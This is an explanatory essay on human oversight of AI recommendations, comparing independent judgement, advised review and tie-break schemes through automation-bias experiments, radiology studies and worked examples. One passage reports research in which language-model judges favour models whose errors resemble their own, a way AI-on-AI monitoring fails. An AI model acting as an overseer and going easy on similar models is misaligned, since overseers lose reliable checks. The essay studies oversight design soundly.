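# Should the Human Evaluator Be Independent of the AI's Recommendation? The Evidence For and Against

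## What it means for an evaluator to be independent of a recommendation

AI systems recommend decisions in medicine, law, finance and education, and a person usually makes the final decision. That person, the evaluator, judges a case on which the system has produced, or will produce, a recommendation: a label, a score or a proposed action. Some researchers want the evaluator to form a judgement without the recommendation, while others want the evaluator to see it. In this debate, the word "independent" refers to several different arrangements.

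A radiologist reads head scans for bleeding in the brain, and an image classifier highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of bleeding. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting to illustrate human oversight of AI, and lists missed or late diagnoses and unnecessary interventions among the risks. The hospital has to decide whether and when the radiologist sees the classifier's output. She could see it together with the scan (concurrent advice), see it only after recording a provisional reading that she may then revise (a judge-first workflow), or never see it.

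### Timing, combination and position

Independence of timing means that the evaluator records a view before seeing the recommendation. For example, a radiologist enters "no bleed", then sees that the classifier gives an 87% probability of a bleed, and keeps or changes her reading. Only her first reading is independent. She makes the final one after seeing the output, so a classifier error can still influence it and affect the patient. The hospital does at least gain a record of where her first reading differed from the classifier's and whether she changed it.

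When the adviser is a person, judging first can also make the adviser less independent. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that people who have already thought hard about a decision are more likely to tell their adviser which way they lean. A classifier that receives only the scan can't be influenced in this way.

Independence of combination goes further, because the radiologist never sees the classifier's output and a fixed rule combines the two readings. When two readings differ on a yes-or-no question, there is no majority, so the rule has to specify what happens. A hospital might treat a scan as a bleed if either reading marks it as one, which catches more bleeds but also raises more false alarms. Or it might send the disputed scans to a second radiologist, a tie-break scheme that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call the hybrid confirmation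 tree in *Beyond AI advice*.

An evaluator has independence of position if she reports to and is paid by someone other than the people who build or use the system. The radiologist on shift does not have it. If she also sees the system's output while she works, she is an embedded evaluator, part of the process that uses the system. The hospital in Gaube and colleagues' example also has a senior radiologist who audits decisions and a clinical safety officer who watches for drift, meaning a change in the classifier's performance over time. Gaube and colleagues allow that several organisations may share oversight.

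An evaluator can easily have one of these properties without another. An outside auditor who sees the classifier's score before reviewing a file is independent in position but not in timing. A staff radiologist who reads each scan before seeing the software's output is independent in timing, even if her head of department bought the software and decides her promotion. An experiment on when people should see advice therefore cannot settle who should employ them, and a rule about reporting lines does not determine what reviewers should see as they work.

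The power to override a recommendation, or make a final decision that departs from it, is different from all these kinds of independence. A radiologist may be able to override an AI tool but have no independence in any sense, because she sees its score before she looks at the scan and answers to the department that chose it. Under a merging rule, she may instead judge in complete isolation but have no power to override, because a colleague's vote can defeat hers.

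This matters because law and policy tend to require oversight in general terms. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires that natural persons oversee high-risk systems. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports an argument by Sterz and colleagues that an overseer is effective only if she has the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise when to do so, control over her own conduct (she is not exhausted, for instance), and the motivation to do the job properly. An override button provides the means to intervene but does not ensure that the other three conditions are met.

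In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

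### One hundred scans

A small example shows where the choice of arrangement can matter. Suppose the classifier is right on 80 scans out of 100 and the radiologist, reading alone, is right on 70. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated, so a scan that misleads the classifier is no harder for her than any other. Both are then right on 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56 scans, and the other combinations can be calculated the same way.

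| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist right** | 56 | 14 |
| **Radiologist wrong** | 24 | 6 |

The two readings agree on 62 scans, correctly on 56 and incorrectly on 6. How the hospital uses the two readings will do little to change these results, although a highlighted region might still prompt a second look. It matters mainly for the 38 scans on which the readings disagree.

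Overreliance means accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and in the disagreements it loses some of the 14 scans that the radiologist would have read correctly by herself. Underreliance means rejecting a recommendation that is right, and it loses some of the 24 on which the classifier could have corrected her. If she keeps her own reading in a share *k* of the 14 and adopts the classifier's in a share *a* of the 24, the number of correct final decisions is

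56 + 14*k* + 24*a*.

A radiologist scores 70 if she never changes her mind, 80 if she always follows the classifier, and 94 if she always knows whether she or the classifier is right. The case for having both a person and a system depends on the difference between 80 and 94.

How much of that distance she covers depends on whether she can tell good advice from bad. If she cannot, she follows the classifier in the same share *f* of disagreements whether it is right or wrong, and her score is 56 + 14(1 − *f*) + 24*f*, or 70 + 10*f*. Her score rises as she trusts the classifier more, but it cannot exceed 80, the score of the classifier alone. To do better, she has to follow the classifier more often when it is right than when it is wrong. For example, if she keeps her own answer in 7 of the 14 cases where only she is right, she can reject the classifier's answer in at most 6 of the 24 where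 only it is right.

These proportions are fairly close to those in real data. Berger and colleagues pooled more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets on subjects that included skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and rearrest. The AI correctly disagreed with the person in 21% of cases and wrongly disagreed in 13%. The assumption that errors are unrelated is more doubtful, because a faint bleed may well be hard for both the software and the radiologist to detect. Shared errors reduce how much each can help the other under any arrangement. If both were wrong on 12 scans instead of 6, with their separate scores unchanged, the disagreements would fall from 38 to 26 and the best attainable score from 94 to 88.

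Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, defines it more broadly as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations, but it helps to distinguish the tendency from its results. On the 6 scans where both are wrong, the radiologist accepts a bad recommendation without bias, since she would have made the same error alone. The bias can appear in the other 14, but identifying them requires knowing what she would have decided without the output, which nobody records under concurrent advice.

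### The early experiments

Research on timing grew out of experiments in which one person advised another. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, studied what they called a judge-adviser system, in which a judge takes advice from one or more advisers and makes the final choice. In their experiment, as described in *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice* (Joaquin, 2023), participants answered two-option questions drawn from the business press, such as whether Americans spend 41% of their food money in supermarkets or in restaurants, and stated their confidence. "Independent" judges chose, then saw the advice, then chose again. "Cued" judges saw the advice before choosing. "Dependent" judges saw only the advice, not the question.

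The independent judges' final choices were the most accurate, followed by those of the cued and then the dependent judges. By Joaquin's account, Sniezek and Buckley attributed this to the independent judges' additional thinking. The result does not carry over directly to a good classifier, because the experimenters assigned the roles of judge and adviser at random, so the advisers knew no more than the judges. Joaquin points out that expert advisers might have reversed this ranking. In the table's terms, the cell where only the adviser is right was no larger on average than the cell where only the judge is right.

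The terms used in this work can mislead. Sniezek and Buckley's "independent" judges did eventually see the advice, so only their initial judgments were independent of it. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, use the clearer name "independent-then-revise" for the same sequence. But they call people who see the advice first "dependent", a word Sniezek and Buckley reserved for judges who could not see the question.

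*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 articles. In the typical laboratory study it reviews, a participant still gives an opinion, receives someone else's, and then revises their own. The participants usually decide within minutes, do not know their adviser, and hold no position in any organisation. We can therefore learn a good deal from such experiments about the timing of advice, but almost nothing about how an evaluator's position in an organisation affects their judgment.

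Research on automation bias began separately, in simulated cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students flew eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, gave no prompt on 6, and gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted on another 6. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

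The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unprompted events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 of the same 6 (3%). Skitka calls these misses omission errors. When the aid gave a false instruction, the students followed it 3.92 times out of 6 (about 65%), although a reliable gauge or map in front of them showed otherwise. These are commission errors, the plainest form of overreliance. Omission errors can also occur in hospitals. A classifier that flags nothing on a scan has in effect recommended "no bleed", and a radiologist who then looks less carefully may miss a bleed she would have found unaided.

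The experiment did much to establish automation bias, but it also shows why people want such aids. The paper's abstract reports that people without the aid did better on a monitoring task. That is true for the unprompted events, but over all 100 events the students with the aid did better, responding correctly to 88.67 compared with 83.68 for the others. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed.

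On average, the students guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were, so they did not follow it because they overestimated its accuracy. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. This correlation suggests, but does not prove, that handing over the task did more harm than misjudging the aid.

In Skitka's second experiment, adding a second person who saw the same screen did not provide an independent check. She compared 48 students working alone with 48 crews of two, all of whom had the aid. The second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did an on-screen reminder to verify or training that told students they must verify. Only training that explained the two errors helped, and it reduced only commission errors, from 3.84 out of 6 under ordinary training to 2.59.

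Professionals, like students, can be misled by automation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related trial in which pilots received a false engine-fire message during a simulated flight. Although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of fire, virtually all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency, a slackening of attention to an automated task when other tasks compete for it, in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

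There are three positions on how to respond to these findings. One is to keep the person's judgement separate from the system's and combine the two by a rule, so that the system's errors cannot sway the person. Another is to show the evaluator the recommendation, because a person who is right less often than the system has more to gain from its advice than to lose. The third is to divide the cases, so that the system decides those it handles well and the person decides those where she knows or sees something the system does not.

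## The case for independence: two separate judgements combined by a rule

A second opinion is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first. A radiologist who misses the same bleeds as the classifier adds nothing, however good she is, but if she misses different ones, each can make up for some of the other's mistakes. Those who favour independence also argue that once she has seen the classifier's output, her errors begin to resemble its errors, so the hospital loses part of the benefit of a second reading.

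The case for independence comes from research on group decisions. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, a companion to *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) explain that a majority vote works well if each voter is right more often than chance and the voters' errors do not overlap too much. Letting people see earlier votes makes their errors overlap more, because one early mistake can spread through the group.

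In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians and language models make different errors. They used 2,133 written cases from an online platform for doctors, with about 40,000 lists of diagnoses from physicians, and gave the same cases to five language models. A fixed rule merged the lists by giving a diagnosis in *r*th place 1/*r* points, weighted by its source's accuracy on a separate set of cases. Four of the five models beat the average physician, yet adding a single physician still improved a model's results. Each model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five in 34 to 54% of cases, and in 30 to 38% of those an individual physician named it, most often in first place. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. Current models probably miss fewer diagnoses,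 and it is unclear whether doctors would still catch about a third of those they miss.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* offers a small illustration of the claim that seeing the output makes errors alike. Intermediate and senior physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after they had help from a language model, and a group counted as right on a case if more than half its members were. The cases that both groups and the model got right rose from 16 to 27, while those that only the model got right fell from 13 to 4. The cases that neither group nor the model got right fell from four to three. The answers clearly converged, but here the convergence helped because the model was right on 36 of the 40 cases. It was never wrong on a case that either group had initially got right, so there was almost no risk that its advice would turn a group's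 correct answer into a wrong one.

Another reason Berger and colleagues give for separation is that people who always see advice may eventually lose the skill to judge without it. They cite studies in which people who relied on GPS learned their surroundings more slowly and less accurately, but acknowledge that the long-term effects of AI advice remain unclear.

### The tie-break scheme and its arithmetic

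In the tie-break scheme, a second radiologist reads only the disputed scans, and neither radiologist sees the classifier's output. The second reading is final, so at least one person has approved every decision.

Let *h* be the probability that a person is right and *m* the probability that the system is. The scheme can reach a correct decision in three ways: the first reader and the system are both right, the first reader is right and the second reader backs her against the system, or the first reader is wrong and the second backs the system. If everyone's errors are unrelated and the two readers are equally good, Berger and colleagues give its accuracy as

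*hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh*.

In the example of 100 scans, the person is right 70% of the time and the system 80%. If their errors are independent, on average they are both right on 56 scans and disagree on 38. A second reader settles the disagreements and gets 70% of them right, which adds 26.6 correct scans and brings the combined accuracy to 82.6%.

An advised person has to settle the same disputes alone, by deciding whether to change her mind. With *k* again for the share of wrong opposing advice that she resists and *a* for the share of correct opposing advice that she adopts, her accuracy is

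*hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*k* + (1 − *h*)*ma*.

Across their ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people adopted correct opposing advice 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 80% of the time. At those rates, the advised person's accuracy is 0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082, or 75.4%. That is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, and combining two separate judgements by a rule appears to do seven points better.

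The 82.6% assumes that errors are unrelated, which the data do not support. If errors were unrelated, the tie-breaker would be right equally often whether the system was right or wrong. But tie-breakers backed the system in 71% of the disputes where it was right and rejected it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. With these rates the scheme's accuracy is 0.56 + 0.14 × 0.47 + 0.24 × 0.71, or 79.6%, just under the system's own 80%. The rates are averages over very different tasks, and the 0.70 and 0.80 are invented, so the results are only an illustration. They suggest that most of the scheme's apparent advantage over the system comes from assuming that errors are unrelated.

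Hiding the output does nothing about the errors that the reader and the classifier would share anyway. One can measure the overlap by comparing how often two judges agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the radiologist and the classifier, chance agreement is 0.62. If the number of scans that both get wrong rises from 6 to 12, agreement rises to 0.74 and κ rises from 0 to about 0.32. In six datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed for the companion paper, κ was above zero between people and machines and also between people. In five of the six, people's answers were more like other people's than like the machine's. A second radiologist is therefore likely to share some of the first one's mistakes too.

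If a hospital used another AI model to break ties and save money, that model could repeat the error it was meant to resolve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models judge the free-text answers of other models. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% from a more accurate model in another family. The mistakes of leading models also grew more alike as the models became more capable.

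The formula also shows how good a system can be before the scheme starts to hold it back. The scheme departs from the system only when two people, judging separately, both go against it. It improves on the system only if two people who agree are more reliable than the system is, and with unrelated errors the probability that they are right is

*h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²).

For readers who are right 70% of the time, the limit is 84.5%. Such readers can improve the accuracy of a system that is right 80% of the time, but they would reduce the accuracy of one that is right 90% of the time to 86.8%. Related errors lower the limit further. As systems improve and readers do not, average accuracy becomes an argument against the scheme, and eventually against any arrangement in which a person can overrule the system without knowing when it is likely to be wrong.

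### The comparison across ten datasets

The study that supports the tie-break scheme is *Beyond AI advice*, a preprint in which Berger and colleagues reanalysed decisions that 1,229 people had made in earlier experiments. None of these people used the scheme. For each case, the researchers took the answers of people who had worked without advice, formed every possible pair of first reader and tie-breaker, and worked out what the scheme would have decided. They then compared the scheme's accuracy with that of people who had seen the system's advice.

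The scheme did better in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.73 to 5.27. Individual results are less certain, because the interval includes zero in four of the ten datasets. One of those four is a skin-cancer study with only 20 dermatologists and 24 images. Still, gains in all ten datasets are unlikely to be due to chance.

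The largest gain is also the least encouraging, because the system alone would have been more accurate than the scheme. The task was to spot fake hotel reviews, and unaided people were right 51% of the time and the system 87%. By the formula, the scheme would be right about 70% of the time, which is still better than advised people did. In the companion paper, the scheme was also less accurate than the machine in all six datasets, although it beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points.

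The scheme also uses more labour. According to the preprint's main text, it needed a second person in between 22% of cases (book reviews) and 49% (hotel reviews), though a supplementary table gives 20% for expert endoscopists. In the illustrative case it uses 1.38 readers per scan, compared with one in the advised arrangement, so part of its advantage may come from having more people. A fairer test would also let the advised radiologist refer doubtful scans to a colleague, but the preprint has no such comparison. For an organisation that already pays for several readings, however, the scheme saves work. A majority vote among three unaided readers, with the third called only to settle a dispute, would need 2.42 readers per scan for an accuracy of 78.4%. In the companion paper's data, the scheme used 28 to 44% fewer human judgements than such a vote.

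Whether a real clinic would get the same results depends partly on how its tie-breakers behave. The people Berger and colleagues used as tie-breakers had judged each case in the ordinary way, without knowing that anyone disagreed about it. A radiologist who receives only disputed scans knows that a colleague and the classifier disagreed about each one. She might take more care, or she might try to guess the classifier's answer. We cannot learn from the reanalysis which she would do, or how the first reader would behave knowing that someone else might settle the case.

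The advised judgements were also collected in different ways. In the deepfake study, the rearrest study and one of the two skin-cancer studies, people recorded an answer, then saw the system's advice and could revise. In the other skin-cancer study and the colonoscopy studies, clinicians judged the same cases first without advice and later with it. In the remaining datasets, one group worked without advice and another with it, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people changed their minds from the difference between the groups. Much of the evidence therefore compares letting people decide whether to abandon their own initially independent judgement with having somebody else cast a deciding vote.

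Advocates of independence worry mainly that people will copy a system's errors. The data contain some copying, since advised people were about five points less accurate than unaided people when the system was wrong. But the system was right 77% of the time, and in those cases advice made people between five and six points more accurate. The scheme beat advised people chiefly because those people rejected correct advice. In the illustrative case, the scheme gets 8.9 scans in 100 right on which the advised person would have rejected a correct output, but gets 4.6 wrong on which she would have resisted a wrong one. The result supports having a second person settle disputes, but gives much weaker support to the fear that seeing the output corrupts the evaluator's judgement.

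### Why advised people gain so little

An advised person may do badly because she cannot tell good advice from bad, or because she takes too little advice overall. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates these two problems. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treating the system's errors as the signal. They distinguish an overseer's sensitivity (how well she detects errors) from her response bias (how readily she reports an error for the same evidence).

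Berger and colleagues turn this round and treat correct advice as the signal. When the person and the system disagree, the hit rate is the share of correct advice that she adopts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that she adopts. Two quantities then describe her behaviour:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A *d*′ of zero means she cannot tell correct from incorrect advice. A positive *c* means she leans towards rejecting advice, and a negative *c* means she leans towards accepting it.

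The pooled rates, 34% and 20%, give a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. Advised people were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad, and they were reluctant to take either. If the radiologist in the example lost that reluctance (*c* = 0) but became no better at telling the two apart, she would adopt 58% of correct opposing advice and 42% of wrong advice, and her accuracy would rise from 75.4% to 78.2%. At this *d*′, she could reach at most 80.4%, by adopting 93% of the correct advice and 85% of the wrong. That is higher than the 79.6% for the scheme with measured tie-breaker rates, and it needs no second reader. But she would then be following the system in nearly every dispute and would be less than half a point more accurate than the system alone. To reach 82.6% with *c* = 0, she would need a *d*′ of about 1.05, more than twice what the pooled rates imply.

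Laboratory work on simpler tasks also finds that people take too little advice. McCarley (2020) reported in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a conference talk, that people with a fairly sensitive automated aid performed close to the least efficient model he compared them with. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently. In medicine, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model. Those with access had a median diagnostic score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without access. Physicians with access could consult the model as they wished rather than receiving a recommendation on every case, but they too gained little from a source that outperformed them.

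The theory suggests helping people recognise when the advice is wrong while still showing it to them. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers can only use cues they notice, and that poor interfaces and a lack of time, attention, motivation or training make this harder. System designers often explain the output to help, for example by highlighting the words or image regions behind it. Four of the ten datasets included explanations, in 16 experimental conditions with about 50,000 further decisions. Berger and colleagues found the scheme more accurate in 11 of the 16, about equal in two and less accurate in three. They found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

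The count of 11 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero in only four of those 11, and in three of these four, participants saw highlighted words or examples but never the system's verdict, so they had no recommendation to accept or reject. In 13 conditions, people saw both a verdict and some supporting information. Among these, the scheme was clearly better in one, a study of skin-cancer diagnosis by dermatologists, and advice was clearly better in two, both from the hotel-review study. Telling people the system's accuracy along with its verdict put them six points ahead of the scheme. There was no clear difference in the other ten.

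Berger and colleagues report that their model correctly predicted whether the scheme or the advised people would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because they calculated the hit and false-alarm rates from the same decisions that the model then predicted. Even so, the model shows that accepting more advice would help most where the system is much better than the person, as with the hotel reviews. Where both are already good, as with the book reviews (88% for people, 84% for the system), an advised person could match the scheme only with much better discrimination.

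### When the purpose is to catch the system's errors

An evaluator's purpose is often to catch the system's errors rather than to improve average accuracy. Developers usually build a system because they hope it will decide better than people, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that the people it was meant to outperform then oversee it. If the system is better on average, the case for keeping a person rests on the errors she catches. Langer and colleagues regard reliable error detection as crucial to effective oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight by its results, which include preventing or reducing harm.

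When the system was wrong, the scheme's decisions in the pooled data were 11.9 points less accurate than those of advised people and 17.2 points less accurate than those of people with no advice. This is partly because the rule requires two people to overturn the system. The rest of the gap arises because the second person is often wrong on the same cases as the system.

The formulas give the following results for the 100 scans, of which the classifier gets 20 wrong.

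| Arrangement | Classifier errors corrected (of 20) | Correct outputs overturned (of 80) | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Radiologist alone | 14 | 24 | 70 |
| Advised radiologist, pooled rates | 11.2 | 15.8 | 75.4 |
| Tie-break scheme, unrelated errors | 9.8 | 7.2 | 82.6 |
| Tie-break scheme, pooled rates | 6.6 | 7.0 | 79.6 |

With the pooled rates, the scheme corrects a third of the classifier's errors. The advised radiologist corrects more than half, but she also overturns more than twice as many correct outputs. She corrects 4.6 more errors and overturns 8.9 more correct outputs than the scheme, so she is the better choice if leaving a classifier error uncorrected is more than about 1.9 times as bad as overturning a correct output. If it is more than about 2.9 times as bad, the radiologist should not see the output at all. The difference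 could be this large if most of the classifier's errors were missed bleeds and most of her mistaken overrides led only to another scan.

A missed bleed, however, harms the patient equally whether the classifier or the radiologist is to blame. A hospital concerned about missed bleeds should therefore count those, and on this measure the scheme has some advantages. Berger and colleagues found that it identified more of the true positives, such as real cancers, than advised people did in all ten datasets, but was better at clearing the negatives in only five. A hospital can also adjust this balance by changing the probability threshold at which the classifier reports a bleed. Berger and colleagues show that lowering the threshold makes the scheme catch more bleeds but raise more false alarms. At the lowest threshold, the classifier calls every scan a bleed, so either radiologist can confirm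 one by herself, while at the highest it never reports a bleed, so both radiologists have to see one. The useful settings lie between these extremes, where the classifier's output still depends on the scan.

The hospital could also keep the separate first reading and change what happens after a disagreement. Reading alone, the first radiologist disagrees with the classifier on 14 of its 20 errors, but the deciding vote then upholds more than half of these 14 errors. The hospital could instead treat all 38 disputed scans as unresolved and order a further test, or have someone examine the scan with both readings and the reasons for them. This would cost more per dispute, and the classifier was right on 24 of the 38. It would also miss the 6 errors that the radiologist and the classifier share, because only a disagreement would prompt a second look.

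An easier change is to choose better tie-breakers. Berger and colleagues ranked people by unaided accuracy in the five datasets where the same people had worked both with and without advice. With a tie-breaker from the top third, the scheme beat advice by 17 points for the weakest first readers and by 5.6 points for the strongest. With a tie-breaker from the bottom third, it did one to three points worse than advice. They suggest giving the role to senior clinicians, who would then see only the disputed minority of cases. Those gains are in overall accuracy, though, and a senior radiologist who is more accurate overall may still misread the scans that the classifier gets wrong.

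## The case for showing the recommendation, and the case for dividing the work

The case for showing a radiologist the classifier's output starts from the fact that she can always ignore it. Suppose she wants the right answer and weighs evidence correctly. She picks whichever diagnosis is more probable given the scan and the output together, so she departs from the diagnosis she would have reached from the scan alone only when the output makes the other one more probable. Some of her changes will be mistakes, but on average seeing the output cannot make her less accurate. She will also do at least as well as the classifier, because she could copy it.

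How much the radiologist gains depends on whether she knows how sure she and the classifier each are. In the example of 100 scans, if she knew only the two overall accuracies, she could do no better than follow the classifier whenever they disagreed. Knowing the probabilities for each scan lets her decide when to follow it. Suppose half of such scans show a bleed, she puts the chance for this one at 10%, and her evidence is unrelated to the classifier's. By Bayes' rule, the combined odds are then her odds multiplied by the classifier's. If the classifier reports 55%, the combined probability is 12% and she keeps her reading, but if it reports 97%, the combined probability is 78% and she changes it.

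The argument holds only if she knows how reliable the classifier is and how much its evidence overlaps with hers, and if she studies the scan as carefully as she would have without help.

### An experiment with professional radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) examined how far professionals meet these conditions. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the experimenters separately varied whether the radiologists also saw an image classifier's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The classifier used none of this history, which can change a diagnosis. For example, a hazy area on an X-ray may be fluid,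 pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while the absence of one makes cancer more likely.

Each radiologist worked under all four combinations. The 159 radiologists in the largest group each read 60 patients, 15 under each combination, and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33, staff of a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients under every combination, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier predictions. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without predictions and then again with them. Five experienced chest radiologists set the standard for a correct reading by giving their own probabilities for each patient, and a condition counted as present if their average was above 50%.

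The classifier was good enough to help most of the participants. It scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists, on a standard measure of how well a reader ranks patients with a condition above patients without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their stated probability and the classifier's shrank by 18.3%. But their readings came no closer, on average, to the experts' verdict, and they took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history did reduce the average distance from the verdict, by 4.0%.

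The benefit of the history is small and may be exaggerated, because the radiologists who saw it were working from the same notes as the five experts who set the standard. Still, the radiologists clearly had something to add, since a formula that combined their unaided readings with the classifier's predictions scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the classifier alone.

The flat average also hides gains and losses that cancelled out. Predictions improved the radiologists' readings when the classifier gave a condition a very low probability, and made them worse when it gave a middling one. They improved the readings of radiologists who had been unsure, and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that the condition was absent. A person who weighs evidence correctly would not lose accuracy in any of these groups, so the radiologists must have been doing a bad job of combining the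 predictions with their own assessments.

### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists changed their estimates with an equation in log-odds:

estimate with the prediction = *b* × (evidence in the prediction) + *d* × (estimate without it).

Correct use of the evidence would make both weights equal to 1. In the model that fitted best, *d* was 0.88 and *b* was 0.26, so radiologists gave the classifier about a quarter of the correct weight. This error alone can't make anyone worse off, because a radiologist who underweights a good prediction still adjusts in the right direction, but not far enough.

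The other error, which can do harm, was that radiologists treated the prediction as if it were unrelated to what they had seen, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have some condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and raises her estimate to 30%. The classifier detects the same shadow, along with a reassuring detail that she missed, and gives an estimate of 25%. That estimate already reflects everything she saw, so 25% is the right answer. But because 25% is above the usual 10%, it looks like a further sign of disease. In odds, 10% is 1 to 9 and 25% is 1 to 3, which is three times as high. If she therefore triples her own odds of 3 to 7, she gets 9 to 7, or 56%, because she has counted the shadow twice.

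With the estimated weights, she would arrive at about 39%. The median radiologist in the study acted as if a missed condition were twice as bad as a false alarm, which means recommending follow-up whenever the probability is above one in three. At 30% she would rightly have recommended no follow-up, but after seeing a prediction lower than her own, she recommends it. In this example, underweighting the classifier's prediction reduces the error. A course that taught her only to trust the classifier more would push her estimate even higher.

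The data show this pattern. When the classifier gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average when they should have lowered them. In the 22.5% of readings where the model implied that double counting would push a radiologist the wrong way, seeing the prediction moved her estimate about four percentage points further from the experts' verdict. Agarwal and colleagues had not registered this model in advance, so it deserves more caution than the main results. But the finding does not seem to depend on one statistical technique. A different estimation method revealed the same two errors in the November 2025 revision of the working paper that Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) first circulated under the same title.

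### Giving each case to the person or the system

If people combine evidence badly, a hospital can divide the cases between them and the classifier instead. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the classifier alone, the radiologist alone or the radiologist with the prediction would do best at each level of the classifier's prediction, counting the radiologist's time at $10 a patient. Their results are mainly for one condition, airspace opacity. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the classifier would decide almost every case. If the cost were high enough, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they would not see the prediction.

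Assisted radiologists get few cases because they are rarely the best choice. Predictions helped radiologists most when the classifier was confident that a condition was absent, but in those cases the classifier alone did better than radiologists with its help. When the classifier was unsure, its predictions made radiologists' readings worse. The division of cases that made the fewest costly errors improved on radiologists working alone and still saved $4.90 of the $10. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI", unless someone can correct their mistakes. If radiologists combined evidence correctly, far more cases would go to an assisted radiologist. Even then, if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the classifier would decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist's reading would not change the result.

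This division has only been calculated from the experimental readings. Radiologists might read the uncertain cases differently if they knew they were receiving only those. The calculation also treats each condition separately, and a hospital would save little if the classifier settled one question about an X-ray but a radiologist still had to open the same image to answer another. The division depends only on the classifier's prediction, so the classifier would decide a case it was confident about even if the doctor's notes contained a warning. The benefit of the clinical history suggests that a better division would also consider the patient's file.

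### A division put to the test

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested a division of this kind in fact-checking. Their method depends on one curve, *V*(*x*), which is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see *x*, the system's probability that a statement is true. If the system's probabilities are accurate, it would be right on its own with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The system should therefore decide alone wherever that number exceeds *V*(*x*), and people should decide the rest.

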